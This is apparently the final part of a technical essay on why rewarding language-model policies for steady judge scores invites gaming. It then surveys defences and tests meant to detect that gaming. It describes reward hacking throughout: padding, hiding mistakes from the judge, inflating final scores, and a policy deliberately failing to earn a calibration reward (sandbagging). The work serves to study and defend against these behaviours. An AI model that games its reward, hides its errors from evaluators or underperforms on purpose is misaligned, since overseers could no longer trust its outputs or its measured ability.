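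A second version ran the network on the digits in both orders and used the difference between the two outputs. This canceled any shift that affected all inputs equally, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added back a shared bias, collapse returned, and in almost every run once the bias was strong enough. Adding the bias gives better evidence that a shared shift causes collapse than taking the difference does, because the difference also builds in the fact that swapping the halves reverses the answer, which may have helped in other ways.

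The theory predicted individual outcomes less well. Simulations based on measurements of the network before training usually underestimated the risk of collapse. One confident network should have been safe, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems prevented the uniform collapse, but accuracy still fell to chance as the network settled on a different pattern unrelated to the task.

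Ding didn't test a pretrained language model or a reward based on steadiness. If the explanation applies to those too, CoVo would be most vulnerable to habits that work on every problem, such as opening with the answer. Every training problem could reinforce that habit, whereas the arithmetic that solves the pens problem helps on only some.

### When a policy's own confidence helps

Training on a small set can be useful in *test-time training*, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition. Accuracy rose and then leveled off, both on those problems and on the 2024 AIME, which wasn't in the training set.

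Training on a small set of problems helped even when the majority votes were wrong. One experiment used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was incorrect and made up more than 40% of its answers. After 100 steps, the majority votes were all still wrong, but accuracy on other competition problems had improved. In a related test, training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two other problems. This is weak evidence, because the model had also learned to answer those two, and only those two, when trained on them directly.

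These gains can't have come from rewarding correct answers. Earlier work that He and colleagues cite attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the expected answer format. This is another reason not to take CoVo's gains after a short run as evidence that its reward picked out sound reasoning.

On larger sets, the starting model matters most. Sharpening helps where the model's preferred answers are usually right, and a short trial run can give some idea of whether they are. He et al. trained seven models with majority voting until the reward agreed with the true reward on fewer than 1% of attempts. This took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, though seven models is a small sample. The trial runs needed no answer key and used less than a fifth as many tokens as the ordinary training.

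Rewarding confidence can also help with writing, which has no answer key. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for text that had a high probability under a version fine-tuned on good writing. The average log-probability is highest when the policy always picks the most likely token, so this reward favors predictable, formulaic text. Even so, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a long-form writing benchmark from 83.1 to 84.5. The score reached 86.3 with a correction that gives extra reward to words the fine-tuning had made more likely, especially less predictable ones. In mathematics, average accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.9% with the plain reward and to 50.2% with the correction.

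A policy can also judge itself by checking its work rather than measuring its confidence. Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target, are hard to solve but easy to check. In work by He and colleagues, models wrote solutions and then judged them correct or incorrect, and that verdict was the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the policy trying to exploit them. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising.

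This worked better than rewarding low entropy, but it depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%.

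## Defences, and tests that reveal gaming

The flat attempt, the stock opening phrases and the confidently wrong answer all earn reward without reaching a right answer. A designer can stop this by paying for steadiness only when the final answer is right. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, this *outcome-gated* reward is

$$R = o\,(1-\lambda s)$$

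Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so a right answer earns at least $1-\lambda/2$. For any λ below 2, every right answer outranks every wrong one, no matter how much the scores vary.

In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) used a similar gate for a different bonus. They trained an agent to search the web and wanted it to keep going when early results were poor. Rewarding every search would have encouraged pointless ones, so they set the bonus at 0.5% of the accuracy reward for each tool call, up to 15%. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however many calls the agent makes.

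Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 59.8% on one search benchmark and by 2 to 4 points on two others. But the training also changed how much earlier material the agent keeps in view, so these gains don't show that the gate helped. The gate relies on a language model that grades the answers and gives partial credit, so a policy that fools the grader opens the gate.

### When every attempt is right

Even with gating, GRPO causes a problem when every attempt in a group is right. Only steadiness differs between the attempts, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, as it did for groups of wrong attempts. The table shows four attempts at the pens problem that all end at 81, with the hypothetical scores used earlier.

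| Attempt | Standard deviation of scores | Gated reward, λ = 0.1 | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired: corrects 86 to 96 openly | 0.217 | 0.978 | −1.21 |
| Repaired, plus 16 restatements | 0.147 | 0.985 | −0.31 |
| Mistake and correction share a sentence | 0.125 | 0.988 | −0.04 |
| Opens with 81 and defends it | 0 | 1.000 | 1.56 |

GRPO strongly discourages the open correction and encourages guessing first, although the rewards differ by about 2%. If the guess had been wrong, the gate would have set its reward to zero, and its advantage would have been −1.73. The other three responses would have had nearly equal advantages of 0.56 to 0.59.

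Groups in which every attempt is right also become more common as the policy improves. With eight attempts per problem, their share rises from 43% at a success rate of 90% to 78% at 97%, so style controls more of the training. As with groups of wrong attempts, a designer can leave out the division or discard groups in which all the outcomes match.

### Rewards that ignore the path

Another approach is to make the route from the first score to the last worth nothing. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

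$$R'_t = R_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here γ discounts later rewards. As *Linking Process to Outcome* explains, any policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best under the original one. With γ = 1, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping terms sum to the final potential minus the initial one.

Suppose the potential is the judge's score, and the judge gives the pens problem 0.4 before the policy writes anything. The repaired attempt then earns +0.2, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, for a total of 0.5. A direct climb from 0.4 to 0.9 also earns 0.5, and the flat attempt earns 0.15. Dips and calm stretches along the way don't change the total. The starting score must be based on the question alone, because otherwise the policy could lower it by opening badly and earn more.

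This *endpoint reward* removes the incentive to keep the judge's confidence steady along the way, but the policy can still gain by inflating the last score. Tiwari and colleagues rewarded the last score in their Skywork run, and the policy learned to raise it without solving more problems.

The full guarantee requires every finished attempt to have the same potential, such as zero, whatever the judge's last score was. The repaired attempt then loses 0.9 at the end and gains 1 for the right answer, for a total of 0.6. The flat attempt loses 0.55 and gains nothing, for a total of −0.4. The totals differ by exactly the outcome reward, and the judge only affects how the credit is spread over the steps.

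A penalty on variance or squared changes can't meet this requirement. The score sequences (0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9) have the same endpoints, but their squared changes add up to 0.29 and 0.03. In text generation, the state includes everything the policy has written, so a designer could define the potential as minus the penalty so far. Each step's penalty would then formally be a change in potential. But to give all finished attempts the same potential, the program would have to add the whole penalty back at the end, so steadier scores would bring no extra reward.

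The training algorithm can also undo the cancellation. The version of GRPO for process reward models subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward before summing them. If that average is 0.1, each additional step subtracts another 0.1 from an attempt's total before scaling, so the total again depends on how many steps the policy writes. Summing each attempt's step rewards before normalizing avoids this.

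### Clipping and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two simpler changes after their policy learned to write endless headings. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces anything above zero with zero:

$$r_k = \min(c_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

A step can then lose reward but never gain any, so repeating steps can't raise the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last gets nothing because the outcome reward already covers the answer. The table shows both methods applied to the repaired attempt, with η set to 0.5 for illustration.

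| Step | Score | Clipping | Delta | Sum of Delta rewards from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the multiplication | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Writes 86 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Corrects it to 96 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Subtracts 15 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.2 | 0.6 | |

Delta's rewards add up to the first step's score, not the last score minus the first. The policy can't increase this total by padding or by smoothing the later scores, though it can still gain from an opening that the judge scores highly. From any step before the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score, so training gives the correction more credit (0.7) than the mistake (0.3).

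Clipping alone still penalizes a visible mistake, even if the policy repairs it. If the program clips first and then applies Delta, the −0.2 cancels out of the total.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five passes over the data, and in every run they also rewarded right answers. The figures are percentages of MATH problems answered correctly. *Greedy* means the model always picks its most likely token, and *sampled* means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

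| Reward added to the outcome reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Clipping | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Clipping, then Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both changes prevented the collapse caused by the raw step scores, which had cut greedy accuracy to 11.2%. The gain over rewarding right answers alone was only about one point. The combination also improved five other models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on almost every measure. By contrast, in tests on artificially padded solutions, dividing the score by length or subtracting a fixed amount per step still let some repetitive solutions outscore the correct one.

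### Conditional reward modelling

*Conditional reward modelling*, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changes what the judge predicts. For each step, the judge estimates $h(t)$, the chance that the attempt becomes unable to reach the right answer at that step, given that it was still able to before. The chance that the attempt is still on course after $t$ steps is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

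The reward for a step is $\log(1-h(t))$, so the rewards for a whole attempt add up to $\log S(T)$, the logarithm of the judge's final estimate of success.

None of these rewards is positive, so padding can't raise the total. If the judge gives each of 20 empty sentences a 1% risk, the sentences together lower its estimate of success by 18%. Openly correcting a mistake doesn't have to lower the total, because the training loss rewards the judge for a high estimate on every solution that ended correctly, including those with a corrected mistake.

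The method uses the potential-based formula, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies of the original reward. When nobody checks the answer, there is no original reward, so the policy maximizes the judge's final estimate, and how well this works depends on the judge.

When trained without checked answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with this judge on most benchmarks. The table shows percentages correct. PQM is a judge that learns to rank steps against each other, and PURE follows *Stop Summation* in using the lowest step score as the reward.

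| Judge or method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 36.7 | 26.6 | 70.0 |
| Conditional reward model | 77.8 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 |

The AIME figures come from 30 problems, so the largest gap in the table, between 43.3% and 10.0%, is a difference of ten problems. The training curves are better evidence about gaming. With the ordinary process reward model and with PQM, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell and the text became almost entirely repetitive. None of this happened during the run with the conditional judge.

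Phrases such as "let's check" also became more common with the conditional judge but hardly increased with the other two. This increase is the opposite of what a penalty on visible doubt would encourage, but it doesn't show that the policy corrected more mistakes.

### Training the judge against attacks

Designers can also look for a judge's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. They added about 1,000 successful attacks to the first model's training data, labelling each as the worse response in a pair, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

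The attack revealed a different weakness in each of three large reward models. One rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, one tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and one gave high scores to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had made the reward model give the worse response a higher score.

Policies trained with the hardened judges kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse. The method also can't find errors that fool both reward models.

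Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05). Among their attacks, the correlation was −0.70. A statistic's relationship with quality can therefore change greatly once a policy optimizes against a judge, and the same could happen with steadiness.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies the idea to single steps. Its generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the judge accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the judge catches, and −1 for leaving the step correct. The judge trains on an equal mix of correct steps from reference solutions and wrong steps from current and past versions of the generator.

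The paper reports that solvers were on average 3.4 points more accurate when guided by this judge than by the strongest earlier process reward model, although averaging the scores printed in the paper gives 2.3. When the judge supplied the training reward, Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 80.0% when the reward was based on the correctness of the final answer. The gain on a set of engineering entrance questions was 10.4 points.

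The hardened judge still accepts some errors, especially misapplied theorems. One solution used the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate, and the judge accepted it. A policy rewarded for steady scores could still exploit errors like this.

A designer could harden a judge specifically against gaming of a smoothness reward by rewarding the generator for wrong steps that don't change the judge's score, whether or not the judge accepts them.

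### Smoothing the judge instead of the policy

A judge's scores can be noisy for reasons unrelated to the reasoning being scored, so it is reasonable to want less noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* removes this noise while training the judge, which learns from people's preferences between finished responses. The training loss adds one penalty for the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and another for the gap between each intermediate score and the next. For both penalties, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as fixed.

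With this restriction, the best score at any point is the expected final score given the text so far. This property keeps a calibrated judge's next score equal to its current one on average. Without the restriction, the best score under the neighbor penalty would be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. The judge would then react too slowly to new evidence, and a policy could exploit the delay.

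The intermediate scores became much more informative. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, accuracy in comparing two responses from their first halves rose from 52.0% to 74.3%. The smoother judge still reacts to errors. When a response listed 10 instead of 8 in the Fibonacci sequence, its score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

Too much smoothing damages the judge. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained with only the penalty on neighboring scores.

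| Weight of the penalty | Mean squared change | Accuracy, first half of response | Accuracy, full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 | 53.4% | 92.6% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 75.5% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 82.1% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 76.7% | 87.3% |

Between weights of 3 and 10, the judge became less accurate although its scores moved no less.

Smoothing the judge differs from rewarding the policy for steady scores because the judge doesn't write the text, and people's preferences limit how far its scores can drift. Policies trained with the smoothed judge were about as good as those trained with an ordinary one, but the experiments didn't test whether the smoothed judge is harder to game.

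### Keeping the score out of training

The correlation between steadiness and correctness is still useful if nobody trains on it. Picking the best of several attempts applies some pressure, but the number of attempts limits it. An attempt that the policy writes with probability $p$ appears at least once among $N$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the flat attempt turns up once in a thousand tries, it can be selected in 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts and 12% of batches of 128. Picking one attempt from $N$ can therefore make the flat attempt at most $N$ times as common. But if the developers then train the policy on the winners and repeat the process, this limit is multiplied by $N$ each round. Three rounds of picking one attempt in 16 could make a rare habit up to 4,096 times as common.

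With a weak judge, even pure selection can do harm. *Linking Process to Outcome* compared judges that picked from 8, 32 or 128 solutions to MATH-500 problems by Llama-3.1-8B:

| Judge | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 47.4% | 44.6% | 45.6% |
| PQM | 51.0% | 48.8% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 48.0% | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Conditional reward model | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

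These changes amount to a few problems out of 500 and could be chance. A clearer case is a conditional judge trained without labels for the first error. With solutions by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 attempts to 38.2% with 128. More attempts gave this judge more chances to overrate a wrong solution. None of these judges selected for steadiness, so how fast a steadiness score would decline is unknown.

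Using unsteadiness to choose which attempts a person checks doesn't train the policy to appear steady, as long as the result doesn't feed back into training. But it misses many errors. In the monotonicity study's pilot, a reviewer who checked only the non-monotone attempts would have read 26% of all attempts and found 38% of the errors. Checking a random sample of steady attempts as well would show how many confident errors remain.

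### Confidence rewards that can't be gamed by failing

Some rewards for confidence come with a proof that they don't encourage wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied policies that give an answer along with a stated confidence $c$. The reward is $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. They call such a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

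- More confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- If the answer is right with probability $p$, stating $c=p$ gives the highest expected reward.
- That highest expected reward rises with $p$, so the policy gains by becoming more accurate.

One family of rewards pays 1 for a right answer and subtracts $k$ times the squared error of the stated confidence, known as the Brier score. An honest policy then expects to earn

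$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

This expression is the same as the one derived earlier for an outcome reward minus λ times the squared changes in a calibrated judge's confidence, with $k$ in place of λ, so the same limit of 1 applies. At $k=2$, a policy with less than a 50% chance of being right gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose and stating a confidence of zero.

Tan and colleagues observed this in training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, and on questions that require combining facts from several documents, some of which the researchers had removed.

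| Reward | Document questions, easy | Document questions, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier score without a reward for right answers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At $k=2$, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard document questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones, as expected from the threshold. Under the gameable rewards, the policy sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On another mathematics set, the same reward did almost no harm, so a good result on one dataset doesn't rule out the problem.

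Meeting the proof's conditions gives a good incentive but doesn't ensure that training succeeds. One reward that met them all still reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which could change the incentives within a group.

A smoothness reward without a check on the answer lacks what all three conditions rely on, because it pays the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that a non-hackable reward must satisfy

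$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same function, this holds only when $f'(c)=0$. A reward that doesn't check the answer can therefore meet this condition only if it is constant, and a policy learns nothing from a constant reward. The proof concerns a single stated confidence, but a perfectly flat confidence trajectory can also be described by a single number.

Scoring the judge's confidence against the result would reverse the ranking of the attempts at the pens problem. If the reward is the outcome minus the average squared gap between the judge's scores and the outcome, the repaired attempt earns 0.81 and the flat attempt earns −0.30. The wrong attempt earns −0.16 if the judge notices the mistake and −0.36 if the policy hides it, so hiding the mistake lowers the reward. This follows from the formula, but the experiments with stated confidence don't test it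 on a separate judge.

### Planting errors

If a policy has learned to keep a judge's confidence steady, that confidence should fall less when an error appears in the policy's text. A tester can check this by planting errors. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why each planted error must be compared with the clean version. Its test uses 100 correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and 300 copies with one fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check.

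In four categories, the fault didn't change the final reply, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply had nothing to detect. A 14-billion-parameter judge with this limited view flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in those categories, and it flagged the clean versions just as often. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of all faults, but it also flagged every clean run.

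For a confidence trajectory, the equivalent measure is the judge's score for the clean step minus its score for the faulty step that replaces it. If the judge gives 0.7 to "12 × 8 is 96" and 0.3 to "12 × 8 is 86", the difference is 0.4. The tester should plant the same kinds of errors in solutions from before and after training. Because a frozen judge doesn't change, a smaller difference after training means the policy's new style hides errors from the judge.

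This doesn't require a large sample. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions, the Qwen judge's score changes had a standard deviation of 0.35. With that much spread, about 190 solutions from each policy are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 in the average drop.

### Re-cutting and padding the steps

A tester can measure how much steadiness comes from line breaks by scoring the same text again with different step boundaries, such as a new step every 50 tokens. To measure the effect of filler, the tester can delete sentences that only repeat earlier ones and score the text again. Steadiness that comes from better reasoning should remain after both changes.

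The judge needs its own padding test before training. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) added repeated sentences to good answers and asked a 7-billion-parameter judge to choose between the original and padded versions. The judge chose the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% of the time in Hindi. Each figure comes from only 40 verdicts, so the difference between the languages is seven verdicts. KC also defines a test that is more relevant to a smoothness reward, in which an agent's trajectory is padded with repeated steps, but reports no results for it.

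### Scoring with a judge the policy never saw

Attacks often work on only one judge. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks on one reward model transferred weakly, and that attacks on the other two did not transfer between them. If a policy's scores are steady only with the judge it trained against, it has probably learned something specific to that judge. Steady scores from other judges are weaker evidence of good reasoning, since the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment also fooled GPT-4.1. A judge used for this test should at least have different developers and training data from the original judge.

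An unseen judge is also noisy. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on safety, toxicity and similar judgments, using cases where judges were likely to be unsure. Repeating the question, adding meaningless characters to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts. A difference of that size between two policies could therefore be noise.

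The same judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts when a scripted user kept objecting, and 62% to 91% when another model chose the objections. Where the right verdict was known, most changes were for the worse. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable under trivial changes, which altered 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Asking a judge the same question several times is therefore a poor test of how it reacts to persuasive text. The objections came in a conversation, so these rates don't apply directly to a policy that writes "verified" after each step.

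### Comparing equally steady attempts

Another test is whether steadiness predicts correctness as well after training as it did before. In the monotonicity study, 27% of attempts on MATH-500 were monotone, and overall accuracy was 39.4%.

Suppose training makes 90% of attempts monotone. If monotone attempts are still right 63.7% of the time, and the others 30.4% of the time, accuracy rises to 60.4%. If the policy has only learned to make its attempts look steady, accuracy stays at 39.4%, and only about 40% of monotone attempts are right. The comparison has to use the same problems before and after training, since steadiness also depends on difficulty.

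### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one policy several times against the same frozen judge, changing only the reward. In the table, $\bar c$ is the mean of the judge's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation.

| Run | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $o$ | Shows what training achieves without the judge |
| Mean only | $\bar c$ | Measures gaming that needs no smoothness term |
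| Variance only | $-s$ | Shows whether the policy can find steady text at all |
| Combined | $\bar c - s$ | Tests the smoothness reward |
| Combined, shuffled | $\bar c - s$, with $s$ from another attempt in the group | Adds the same noise without an incentive to be steady |
| Outcome-gated | $o(1-s)$ | Tests the simplest defence |

The most important comparison is between the combined run and the mean-only run. If both collapse into empty text, the judge was easy to fool and the experiment provides little evidence about steadiness. The judge should therefore give low scores to empty sentences before training starts, which rules out the Qwen judge that gave full marks to a single opening line.

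The policy should be able to solve the training problems some of the time, perhaps between 20% and 80%, so that correct solutions can compete. A fixed rule should cut the text into steps. The main runs should omit division by the standard deviation, and a second set should include it. Each run needs several random seeds and well over 1,000 training steps, because gaming can appear as late as the refusals did in Liu and colleagues' runs.

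The policy's text should then go through all the tests, with these results for the combined run:

| Measurement | Evidence of gaming | Evidence against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the scores become steadier | Falls below the mean-only and shuffled runs | Matches or exceeds both |
| Drop in confidence at planted errors | Shrinks during training | Stays the same |
| Steadiness after re-cutting and removing repetition | Returns to its starting level | Mostly remains |
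| Steadiness with an unseen judge | Hardly improves | Improves about as much |
| Accuracy among equally steady attempts | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Open corrections | Disappear while uncorrected errors remain or increase | Become rarer because the policy makes fewer errors |

The other runs help explain the result. If the variance-only policy hasn't found flat text by the end of training, the judge's scores are harder to keep steady than the formulas suggest, which would be evidence against the whole concern about gaming. If the outcome-gated policy stays accurate but stops correcting itself openly, rewarding steadiness has changed its style more than its ability.
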